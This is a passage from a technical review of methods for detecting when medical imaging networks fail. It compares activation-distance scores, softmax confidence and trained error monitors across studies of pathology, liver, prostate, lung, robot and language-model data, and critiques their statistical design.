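The Mahalanobis distance was much better than softmax confidence at finding marked images but worse at finding errors, and on breast images it found errors barely better than chance. Anthony and Kamnitsas computed it in an early layer, where such marks are easiest to detect, but they report that it was similarly weak at finding errors in every layer they tried. Softmax confidence also scored only 0.66 or below at finding errors.

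To find out how the marks affected the diagnoses, the researchers covered them by hand in all 478 marked images, using patches from elsewhere in the same image. Some diagnoses were wrong only when the mark was present, while others were correct only when it was present, and the network could be highly confident in both cases. One possible explanation is that a ruler happens to resemble a pattern the network associates with a diagnosis.

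Failure detection is flawed as a test because it counts a correct diagnosis as a success even when the diagnosis depends on a ruler in the image, and the network may get a similar patient wrong without the ruler. In the VGG16 networks, discarding low-confidence predictions increased the share of such diagnoses among the marked images that remained. Discarding images with a high Mahalanobis distance removed more of the marked images, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than those for the original set.

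Anthony and Kamnitsas then applied both filters in turn. The remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them depended on a mark, but more images were sent back to the doctor. The comparison would be more informative if each filter had discarded the same number of images, because a stricter filter has an advantage whatever it measures.

*Homogenization of multi-institutional chest x-ray images in various data transformation schemes* also found that, for chest X-rays from several hospitals, a larger Mahalanobis distance from the training data did not necessarily mean worse classification.

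### Results on the OpenMIBOOD benchmarks

In the broadest medical comparison of OOD detectors, Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods that need no retraining. They used three networks, which respectively recognise dividing cells in tissue, surgical instruments and Alzheimer's disease. The table shows the AUROC for near-OOD images, which resemble the training images but differ in content, such as the type of cancer, the instruments or the brain disease.

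| Method | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Residual | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| ReAct | 0.574 | 0.484 | 0.702 | 0.587 |
| ASH | 0.560 | 0.402 | 0.765 | 0.576 |
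| RankFeat | 0.518 | 0.453 | 0.747 | 0.573 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |

Scores based on distances or directions in activation space did much better than softmax confidence. ReAct, ASH and RankFeat, which change the activations but still rely on the output, were only slightly better than softmax. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, softmax misses 92% of near-OOD images on average, the penultimate-layer Mahalanobis distance misses 51%, and the multi-layer version misses 12%.

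Softmax did badly partly because the networks were often more confident on unfamiliar images. When the surgery network identified an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic operations on pigs. On photographs, however, output-based scores tend to do better than activation-based ones. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that activations may form tighter groups on medical images because these images vary less and have fewer classes.

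They warn against taking the top result at face value. The method that uses many layers sets its weights using examples of OOD images, which a hospital would not have for an unforeseen problem. Its success also comes largely from detecting changes in image appearance rather than content. It separated canine tumours almost perfectly when they also came from a different scanner and institution, but did much worse on a different human tumour type from the same scanner and institution as the training images.

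The results for scanner changes support this explanation. On tissue images that differed from the training data mainly in the scanner, the AUROC was 0.992 with many layers and 0.586 with the penultimate layer alone. The early layers, which a new scanner affects most directly, probably account for the gap. However, the mitosis and blood-cell studies found that being able to identify a scanner does little to predict how much performance falls on its images.

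Missing an OOD image can be harmless. The detectors had difficulty with moderate surgical smoke, which often covers only parts of the image that contain no instruments. The network was trained to identify instruments, so it probably encodes little about smoke in the background, and such smoke may not affect its output.

OpenMIBOOD measures OOD detection and does not check which individual predictions were wrong. This matters little for a brain tumour, since the network has no label for it and any prediction would be wrong. It matters more for a new scanner, where many predictions may still be correct. All the methods with adjustable settings were also tuned on images from the same near-OOD collections as the test images, though not on the test images themselves, so their results may be better than a hospital could expect.

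### Detecting failed liver outlines

Woodland and colleagues tested how well activation distances detect failures. They counted a liver outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.95. For one network they lowered the limit to 0.80, because only one of its outlines reached 0.95. The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting failures at its best setting.

| Network and scans | Failures | Mahalanobis, all activations | Mahalanobis, reduced | Nearest neighbours | Softmax |
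|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, small MRI set | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Swin UNETR, larger MRI set | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| nnU-Net, larger MRI set | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| nnU-Net, CT | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

On MRI, Mahalanobis distance was nearly useless with the full activations but worked well with reduced ones. Activation distances were far better than softmax on the larger MRI set, but softmax was slightly better on the small MRI set and on CT. The large advantages are less certain than they look because one depends on seven failures and the other on three successes, and because Woodland and colleagues chose the best settings using the same test scans.

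Distance also did not reliably predict failure for one patient with a large liver tumour. Six MRI scans from this patient had much higher distances than the others, but the quality of their outlines varied widely.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) studied a network already in clinical use. They took one routine scan from each of 400 patients in their own hospital's database and 100 patients in an external database. The external scans came from 69 sites in seven countries. The network's liver outline counted as a failure if at least two of three readers judged that it needed major editing, meaning changes on at least 10% of the liver slices. The network failed on 13 internal scans and five external ones. Common causes included an enlarged left lobe, multiple cysts and metastases.

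None of the six detection methods uses hidden activations. Softmax confidence, energy scoring and temperature scaling use the network's output. The other three compare the five networks in the system's ensemble, which outline every scan anyway. Ensemble variation measures how much their output probabilities differ. Pairwise Dice measures the overlap between their outlines, and pairwise surface Dice measures the share of the outlines' surfaces that lie within 2 mm of each other.

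| Method | Internal sensitivity | Internal specificity | Internal AUROC | External sensitivity | External specificity | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Energy scoring | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Ensemble variation | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
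| Pairwise Dice | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Pairwise surface Dice caught all 18 failures, but most of its alarms were false because failures were rare. In the internal group, a specificity of 0.88 means about 46 false alarms among the 387 good outlines, so only 13 of about 59 alarms were correct. In the external group, five of about 27 were correct. Even with the false alarms, a reviewer would need to check only about 59 of the 400 internal scans.

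Perfect sensitivity is also less certain than the reported confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 suggests. Bennett and colleagues calculated that interval by resampling the observed failures, and because none of those were missed, no resample could include a miss. A standard exact 95% interval has a lower bound of 0.75 for 13 out of 13 failures detected and 0.48 for five out of five.

The external results show that a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold. Pairwise surface Dice ranked failures above successes almost perfectly, so some threshold would have produced very few false alarms. But Bennett and colleagues had set theirs beforehand on 400 other patients, to maximise sensitivity plus specificity. It raised an alarm whenever the networks agreed on less than about 99.7% of the surface, which was too strict for scans from other hospitals.

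The failures used to set the threshold were also labelled differently from those in the test groups. A single radiologist labelled those 400 scans and found 52 failures (13%), while the majority vote found 3% in the internal test group and 5% in the external one. By the same radiologist's labels alone, 10% and 12% of the test outlines would have counted as failures. The vote may have left mainly the clearer failures, which are probably easier to detect.

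Agreement between networks can also miss failures, because five networks trained on overlapping sets of scans can make the same mistake. But it was clearly better than a single output here, and it takes little extra computation when an ensemble is already running.

The CT network in Woodland and colleagues' study appears to be the same model, as it has the same numbers of training and test scans and the same average Dice score. The best activation distance for detecting its failures had an AUROC of 0.68, slightly below softmax. Neither study compares activation distances with agreement between the five networks for this CT model.

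## Training a monitor to predict errors from activations

With a distance score, any departure from the training activations counts as a warning, even if it never leads to an error. A developer who has examples of the network's errors can learn which departures lead to them by training a second, much smaller model, called a monitor. The developer runs the finished network on labelled cases, records the activations, marks each output as right or wrong, and trains the monitor to predict the mark from the activations, leaving the original network unchanged. The monitor then estimates the probability of error for each new scan, and scans with an estimate above a threshold go to a doctor.

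The simplest monitor is a logistic regression. For activations $z$, it computes

$$P(\text{error}\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose one unit responds to the scanner and another to a sharp lesion edge, and the network makes most of its errors when the edge unit is low. Training might give the two units weights of 0 and -2, with $b=1$. A scan with an edge activation of 2 then has an error probability of 5%, and a scan with an edge activation of 0 has one of 73%, whatever the scanner unit does. A Mahalanobis distance would rise with an unusual value of either unit.

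### Labels, layers and training shifts

The labels determine what the monitor can predict. A diagnosis can be labelled simply as right or wrong, but labelling an outline requires a cut-off, so the same liver outline can count as a failure with a Dice cut-off of 0.95 and a success with a cut-off of 0.80. The labelled cases should also be ones the network was not trained on, because it makes fewer errors on its training cases, and perhaps different ones. Errors can be scarce even on new cases. Bennett and colleagues' clinical liver network failed on 13 of 400 routine scans, and at that rate experts would have to review about 3,100 scans to find 100 failures.

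The scarcity of failures also affects the choice of layers and features. Recording several layers lets the monitor detect more kinds of error, from a misread texture to a confusion between two tissues. But a monitor trained on thousands of features and a hundred failures can easily fit patterns that hold only by chance.

A developer can get more failures to train the monitor on by adding distorted images or scans from other collections. The monitor may then learn to recognise those changes instead of the errors they cause. To find out whether it would work at an unfamiliar hospital, researchers have to test it on a distribution shift it wasn't trained on.

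### Reading concepts from a cancer segmentation network

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, built a monitor for networks that outline tumours. Its features come from sparse autoencoders, which address the problem that one unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations $h$ as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. It computes a strength for each item and then rebuilds the activations from the strengths:

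$$s=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}s+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes the rebuilt activations $\hat h$ close to the original ones while keeping most strengths at zero. The standard way is to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |s_i|,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the strengths. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 4, and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or the third alone with strength 5. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the third direction gives a lower total and a shorter description. If that direction is active mainly on tumours, researchers call it a tumour concept.

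Ma and colleagues retrained MedSAM, a segmentation model with a vision transformer encoder, for each type of cancer. They fitted a separate autoencoder to each of six layers, from the first to the eleventh. Each autoencoder has 1,536 concepts and uses about eight to describe an image patch, a number they enforced directly instead of through $\lambda$. The monitor is XGBoost, which adds small decision trees one by one, each correcting the errors of those before it. It receives all 9,216 concepts from the six autoencoders. The failure labels came from the segmentation network's own training and validation scans, so some examples were scans the network had already fitted.

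The prostate cancer experiment used 1,500 MRI examinations from three Dutch centres, 240 of them for testing. Failed cases activated fewer concepts than successful ones, and activated them more weakly. In one example, a concept that overlaps with annotated tumours was strongly active for a correct outline and almost inactive for a wrong one. Doubling this concept's strength inside the network lowered the Dice score by 0.173, because the network marked more healthy tissue as tumour. Changing a random concept raised the score by 0.035. The tumour concept therefore influences the outline rather than merely correlating with it.

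The monitor was tested without retraining on Prostate158, a separate collection of 158 prostate MRI examinations that represented a shift absent from training. It predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.736, while four scores based on the network's output were close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.531. The monitor's result is still far from sufficient for clinical use, because a threshold that catches 95% of one group would also catch 64% of the other.

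The output scores may have been weak competitors. One of them, maximum softmax probability, had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, possibly because the highest confidence anywhere in an image was always near 1. Ma and colleagues report results for a better competitor only for the Dutch data, not for Prostate158. They flipped each image or changed its brightness, and used disagreement between the resulting outlines as the warning. This method had an F1 score of 0.592 for detecting failures, compared with 0.635 for the concept monitor. It requires running the network six times, while the concept monitor adds about 40% to the time of a single run.

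They also did not train a monitor on the original activations, so it is unknown whether the autoencoders improve detection. The monitor may not need all 9,216 concepts either. On Prostate158, the number of active concepts differed between successes and failures by 1.2 standard deviations. If the counts in both groups are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, the count alone would have an AUROC of about 0.80, higher than the trained monitor's 0.736. The two figures may not cover exactly the same cases, but it would be easy to compare the count and the monitor on the same ones. The count could also partly reflect lesion size, because small lesions cover fewer patches and tend to have lower Dice scores.

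The monitor can also delete the patches it classifies as wrong, but on the Dutch data this lowered the average Dice score from 0.513 to 0.501. Deletion cannot restore a tumour that the network missed. Missed tumours may be more dangerous than false positives, but there is little evidence that the monitor detects them, because the failures in Ma and colleagues' analysis of single concepts are false positives.

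### Random forests around the predicted tumour

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, trained a monitor with a different kind of label. Their network outlines lung tumours in CT scans, and the monitor predicts whether a scan comes from a lung cancer patient or from one of four other collections. Two of these contain chest scans, one from patients with blood clots in the lungs and the other from patients who tested negative for COVID-19. The third contains scans of kidney cancer, and the fourth contains scans of healthy pancreases.

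The network outlined at least one supposed tumour in almost 90% of the scans from these collections. The monitor takes four cubes from each scan, each 12.8 cm wide and containing a predicted tumour. It averages the activations from five encoder stages over each cube, which gives 1,488 features. A random forest (a set of decision trees trained on random parts of the data) scores each cube, and the scan's score is the average of its cube scores. Restricting the features to the area around the outline should help when the rest of the chest looks normal.

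The table gives the AUROC for separating the other collections from lung cancer scans. "Highest raw score" is the network's score for tumour before softmax, averaged over the predicted tumour. The hand-designed features describe the shape and texture of the outlined region. For the last row, the forest was trained without the collection being tested.

| Method | Blood clots | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
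|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.886 | 0.866 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Highest raw score | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.959 | 0.935 |
| Mahalanobis distance, same activations | 0.873 | 0.845 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Forest, hand-designed features | 0.887 | 0.913 | 0.962 | 0.961 |
| Forest, activations | 0.958 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Forest, activations, collection left out | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

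The forest did best when its training included scans from the collection it had to detect. When that collection was left out of training, the forest's advantage over the highest raw score fell from 0.070 to 0.024 on one chest collection and from 0.040 to 0.017 on the other. It then missed 43% of COVID-negative scans at the standard threshold, slightly more than the 42% that the raw score missed. The test scans were still not entirely unfamiliar, because the other chest collection remained in training.

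But the forest still did better than the Mahalanobis distance on unseen chest collections, by 0.039 and 0.065, with the same activations. Training on some unfamiliar scans evidently helped it detect others. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan got an average AUROC above 0.90 with only 20 lung cancer scans and 20 others, so the training set need not be large.

On COVID-negative scans, the forest's 95% interval (0.899 to 0.960) overlaps that of the highest raw score (0.851 to 0.931). The paper nevertheless describes the forest's advantage over every other method as statistically significant, on the grounds that the intervals do not overlap.

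The labels limit what these results show about errors. Any lung tumour outlined in a scan of a healthy pancreas is an error, so detecting that collection also detects the error. Among lung cancer patients, though, the forest learns to give good and bad outlines the same label. The forest may also detect differences in how the collections were scanned, which don't necessarily cause errors.

### Treating activations across layers as a signal

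Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, started from the idea that activations change less smoothly from layer to layer when a network is about to make an error. The proposed measure, spectral drift, compares the frequencies in neighbouring layers:

$$D_k=\lVert F(A_k)-F(A_{k+1})\rVert.$$

Here $A_k$ is the set of activation maps at recording point $k$, and $F$ separates each map into slow and rapid variations across its positions. A map that alternates between high and low activations has more high-frequency content than one that changes gradually.

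The monitor records a ResNet-50's activations at five points. At each point, it computes 64 frequency features, 32 features from wavelets (which measure variation at several scales) and 16 from the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. A small recurrent network processes the five sets of features in sequence, both forwards and backwards, and outputs a probability of error. Training began with ordinary errors, then added rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally images deliberately altered to cause errors.

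Arunan tested the monitor only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and on errors made without a distribution shift. The average AUROC over three training runs was 0.790, but the individual results were 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one of the three runs did no better than chance. With the smaller ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.519.

The comparison with other methods is doubtful because two of their scores suggest a problem with the baselines or the test cases. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.505, although it reached 0.62 to 0.66 even on the marked medical images of Anthony and Kamnitsas. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.327, so far below chance that reversing its scores would have made it the second-best method, at 0.673. The paper also takes both training and test errors from the validation images without describing how it separates them, so memorisation could explain some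 of the monitor's success.

There is little evidence that spectral drift itself predicts errors. Its average was 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct predictions, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If spectral drift is normally distributed in both groups, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. In the one run tested, removing the frequency features from the monitor raised its AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, while removing the wavelet features or the simple statistics lowered it.

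### A robot monitor under a second kind of shift

Only Prostate158 and the left-out CT collections test these three monitors on shifts absent from training. Studies of robots and language models test how monitors handle unfamiliar shifts more directly, because researchers can create many different shifts and as many failures as they need.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, it completed 57 of 100 attempts at five tasks, and 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. Mahato and Ren trained a logistic regression on activations from one of the model's 32 blocks to recognise the last steps before a failure.

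With the rectangle present, a monitor using activations from the best of three blocks predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a score based on how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly. The 0.972 is too optimistic an estimate for new attempts because the training and test attempts had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren therefore present it as evidence that the activations contain information about errors, not as a forecast of performance.

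When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same monitor's AUROC was 0.689. It had learned more than how to recognise a black rectangle, but much of its performance did not carry over. A simpler monitor measured only how far the activations lay along the line from the average successful attempt to the average failed one. Its AUROC fell only from 0.654 to 0.635, and the more flexible monitor's lead shrank from 0.318 to 0.054.

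The monitor also raised 3.32 alarms per attempt when nothing was wrong with the image, at a threshold meant to be exceeded in only 5% of steps. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since the robot often fails even with a clear image. But warnings this frequent would be hard to act on, and the AUROC does not reflect how often they occur.

### Three signals that transferred better than eight

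Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, avoided using individual activations as features. They measured how a robot's actions and observations depend on each other over a short period. One of their signals is the entropy of the actions, which is low when the robot freezes and high when it moves erratically. Another is the mutual information between one action $A_t$ and the next,

$$I(A_t;A_{t+1})=H(A_{t+1})-H(A_{t+1}\mid A_t),$$

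which is the reduction in uncertainty about the next action from knowing the present one. Suppose a robot moves left and right equally often. The entropy is then 0.69. If it strictly alternates, each move determines the next and the mutual information is also 0.69. If it moves at random, the mutual information is 0. The third signal measures how closely actions match the changes the robot observes, and it drops when the robot behaves as if it were holding an object that it failed to grasp.

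Yang and colleagues started with eight such signals and kept these three. They averaged balanced accuracy (chance is 0.50) over two transfers, one to a newer control model and one from simulation to a real robot with a different model.

| Monitor | Familiar conditions | After transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Three signals | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All eight signals | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Best pair | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Best single signal after transfer | 0.84 | 0.77 |

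Adding the five extra signals barely changed the monitor's performance under familiar conditions but reduced it after the transfer. Monitors with too few signals also transferred poorly. The three-signal combination may look somewhat better than it is, because the comparison covers many combinations but averages over only two transfers.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the model's internal activations with the robot's executed movements and its readings of its own joint positions, which anyone can record from outside the model. Under familiar conditions, balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.881 to 0.880. After transfer, internal activations gave 0.865 and external recordings gave 0.794. Internal access therefore helped only under a shift, and not in every combination of inputs. Combining internal activations for the actions with external joint readings gave the best result on the newer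 control model, 0.913, but only 0.547 on the real robot.

Three other monitors, which classified the control model's activations directly, fell to 0.50 on the newer model, even though the tasks were the same. Units in separately trained networks need not match, so a rule learned on one may be meaningless on the other. A hospital that updates its diagnostic network should therefore expect to retrain such a monitor. Yang and colleagues needed no labelled failures from the new robot, but they needed recordings from it to compress its activations into a comparable form.

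### Middle layers and output probabilities in language models

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, training over 2,000 monitors to predict whether a language model's answers were reliable. They tested each monitor on familiar data and on increasingly different data. In the largest shift, the task changed from answering questions to summarising, or the reverse.

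Their score measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as answers are removed in order of predicted risk, highest first. A perfect order scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one worse than random scores below 0. The table gives the results for short answers by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. "Output probability" is the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer, and computing it doesn't require a trained monitor.

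| Warning score | Familiar data | New dataset after varied training | Trained on other tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Monitor on the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | -0.14 |
| Output probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Monitors trained on the middle layer did only slightly better than those trained on the last layer on familiar data, but much better after a change of task. Those trained on early layers also transferred poorly. The choice of features, too, mattered more under a shift. Averaging activations over all the words of an answer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 under a shift, while using only the last word scored 0.57 and 0.20. The monitor's design mattered less, though purely linear monitors were sometimes less robust.

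For short answers, almost no monitor did better than output probability under any shift. For long answers, output probability did not predict errors, scoring -0.01. The middle-layer monitor scored 0.32 on familiar data but only 0.03 to 0.12 under a shift.

The results for long answers also depended on the definition of a good answer. Stacey and colleagues mainly judged answers with a program that checks whether they agree factually with a reference. When they trained the monitor on another language model's judgements but still tested it against the program's, its score on familiar data fell from 0.39 to -0.08. Monitors transferred better when both training and testing used the language model's judgements. The choice of labels can therefore make a monitor appear robust or fragile even when the data hasn't changed.

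### What applies to clinical imaging

In all three studies, good results on familiar data were a poor guide to performance after a shift. The choice of block input, signals or layer could make almost no difference on familiar data but a large one after the shift. Ma and colleagues compared layers for the prostate monitor only on the Dutch data, where all six layers together had an F1 score of 0.635, compared with 0.576 for the two deepest and 0.445 for the two earliest. It is not known whether using all six would also be best at another hospital.

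Stacey and colleagues' results also suggest why monitors fail. New linear monitors trained on each dataset separately could still predict good answers, so the activations had kept the relevant information, but its relation to the errors had changed. This change corresponds to the last term in the earlier formula for the drop in accuracy, the loss from being wrong more often about images with the same activations. A monitor trained at the old hospital learns the relation there and cannot detect that it is different at the new hospital.

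The specific choices made for language models and robots may not carry over to medical imaging. Moving from answering questions to summarising changes the task, while a new scanner leaves the task the same and mainly affects early layers. A language model's last layers specialise in choosing the next word, and a U-Net, with its skip connections, has no clear equivalent. The robot signals need a series of actions, but a network normally processes a scan once. A video examination such as heart ultrasound would be closer, although the network's output does not affect the next frame.

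A hospital could test one idea from the language study with little extra work. Stacey and colleagues combined the middle-layer monitor with output probability, giving output probability more weight as the Mahalanobis distance from the training data grew. For short answers by Llama 3.1, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 under a shift. It works only if the output stays informative when the activations become unusual, and it failed for long answers because the output was uninformative. The same problem could arise on Prostate158, where softmax confidence was no better than chance.

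## Testing a measure before relying on it

Several results in the preceding sections seem less convincing because researchers chose a layer after seeing which one worked, or tested a monitor only on shifts used to train it. A developer can avoid most of these problems by making six decisions, in this order, before seeing any test results: which errors to predict, which layer and formula to use, which baselines to compare with, which hospitals to hold out, how to report uncertainty, and how to set the threshold.

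Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, settled most of these in advance, which makes their study a good example to follow. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ChestX-ray14. They tested both on 21,834 other radiographs from that collection, 720 CheXpert radiographs from Stanford and 3,000 radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network classified eight or twelve findings per radiograph as present or absent, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

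### How a saliency map relates to activations

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that contributed to a network's output. Developers often show it next to the network's diagnosis, hoping a doctor will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image.

Grad-CAM, a common method, builds the map from the activations of a late layer. In DenseNet-121, the network averages each filter's activation map $A_k$ over all positions, multiplies the average by a weight $w_{kc}$ and adds up the results to get the raw score $z_c$ for finding $c$. Grad-CAM applies the same weights without averaging first:

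$$M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v).$$

It then replaces negative values with zero. Before that replacement, the average of the map over its $H \times W$ positions is exactly the raw score minus a constant $b_c$:

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=z_c-b_c.$$

Suppose a map has four positions with values of 5, 1, -2 and 0. Their average is 1, so the score is 1 above its constant. If the 5 were in a corner of the image instead of over a lung, the score and the confidence would be the same. The map contains both the evidence for the score and its location, but the network discards the location when it averages.

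Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number, anatomical enrichment:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's total that lies in the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

$E$ is the chest's share of the map's total divided by its share of the image. The division is needed because hospitals frame the chest differently. If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, $E$ is 1.5, while an evenly spread map gives 1. The exact link between map and score does not hold for the transformer, so the study also used LIME and SHAP, two methods that attribute the output to parts of the image instead of to one layer's activations.

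### State the task, then fix the measure

The task should specify which errors the measure has to predict. Chapagai and colleagues' main hypothesis was that adding enrichment to the network's confidence would improve detection of wrong decisions at new hospitals. Their primary test covered findings the network reported as present, so the errors were false positives.

Testing on a vaguer task, such as detecting unfamiliar images, can make a useless score look good. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph classifier that was right for 93.7% of the original test images and 80.4% of brightened copies. Suppose a detector flags every brightened image and no original one. With 1,000 images of each kind, it flags 196 of the 259 errors but also 804 correct predictions. Its AUROC for errors is 0.65 across both groups of images,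 but 0.5 within each group.

When researchers pool data from hospitals with different error rates, a score that detects the scanner produces the same pattern as one that detects mistakes. Separate results for each hospital are therefore more informative than a pooled figure.

Next, the developer should choose the layer, the formula and the direction (whether a high value counts as a warning) before testing the measure. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unrelated measures on 15 models, and none of them has any real connection to performance. The best will still have a correlation of about 0.5 on average, by chance. Trying 20 layers of one network inflates the best result less, because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still inflates it. Two signs that a layer was picked after the fact are that it predicts well while the other layers do poorly, and that it predicts much worse at another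 hospital.

Developers can safely explore on data set aside for that purpose. For example, they can compare every layer on data from some hospitals, as long as they settle on one before testing it on data from others. Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses before the analysis and labelled everything they added later as exploratory.

### Compare with accuracy and confidence

When a measure is used to choose between models, the baseline is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and both must be tested on the same model comparisons. The two success rates published for Chou and colleagues' ImageNet test did not seem to cover the same comparisons. When a measure is used to estimate a drop in performance, the natural baseline is the change in average confidence. For single scans, the baseline is softmax confidence, and none of the more advanced scores that Bernhardt and colleagues tested consistently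 beat it.

A measure can predict errors well on its own and still add little or nothing when combined with softmax confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied how to detect photograph classifiers' errors from penultimate-layer activations. Measuring an image's activation distance from training images of its predicted class, instead of from all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points when the distance was combined with softmax confidence, probably because class-based distance and confidence both depend largely on how clearly an image belongs to one class.

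Activations did improve the ranking of errors in Shin and Kim's study. They measured the distance only in low-variance directions, as Residual does, and combined it with confidence, choosing every setting on ID data. The combined score ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift. The gains were largest on natural shifts and small where confidence already worked well. The gains for two versions of one transformer were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

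Chapagai and colleagues' confidence baseline used two signals. One was the margin, the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold, and the other was how much the prediction changed when they mirrored the image. They fitted one logistic regression on these two signals and another that also included enrichment. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from false positive findings.

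| Network and source | False positives | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ChestX-ray14 | 5,908 of 9,296 | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 (-0.001 to 0.005) |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 226 of 480 | 0.607 | 0.487 | -0.009 (-0.021 to 0.004) |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 656 of 1,160 | 0.685 | 0.618 | -0.023 (-0.032 to -0.016) |
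| ViT-B/16, ChestX-ray14 | 6,267 of 9,603 | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 (-0.002 to 0.002) |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 330 of 679 | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 (0.000 to 0.010) |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 946 of 1,502 | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 (-0.004 to 0.007) |

Enrichment alone was close to chance in five of the six rows. The intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding it, which is stronger evidence that it adds little than a nonsignificant result alone would be. The maps were usually concentrated on the chest for both false positives and correct findings. LIME and SHAP gave no better warning than Grad-CAM.

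Confidence was the more useful signal, though a modest one. In Hanoi, 57% of the findings that DenseNet-121 reported were false. The false share was 42% among the half with the largest margins and 50% among the half with the highest enrichment. Margin alone also outperformed margin combined with the mirror test there (0.685 against 0.669), so the simplest baseline is worth reporting separately.

The result was different for findings that the network missed. With labels from the new hospital, adding enrichment raised the AUROC for detecting these misses at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16. But the analysis was exploratory, and the gains almost disappeared when the detector was transferred unchanged from the training source.

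### Hold out whole hospitals and kinds of shift

A random split puts images from the same hospital, and sometimes from the same patient, into both the training and the test data. A monitor can then do well by learning that hospital's peculiarities. Chapagai and colleagues fitted their detectors on half of the ChestX-ray14 test patients, evaluated them on the other half, and then applied them unchanged to images from Stanford and Hanoi.

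This design showed that the weight on enrichment changed sign between datasets, which a test at one hospital would have missed. On ChestX-ray14, DenseNet-121's more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors once the detector accounted for confidence, so enrichment received a weight of -0.071. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector on labelled Hanoi radiographs, the weight was +0.348. The original detector had therefore counted concentrated maps as evidence of error on the Hanoi radiographs, where they went with fewer errors at a given confidence. Even with the corrected weight, enrichment brought no clear gain (+0.009, interval -0.008 to 0.024).

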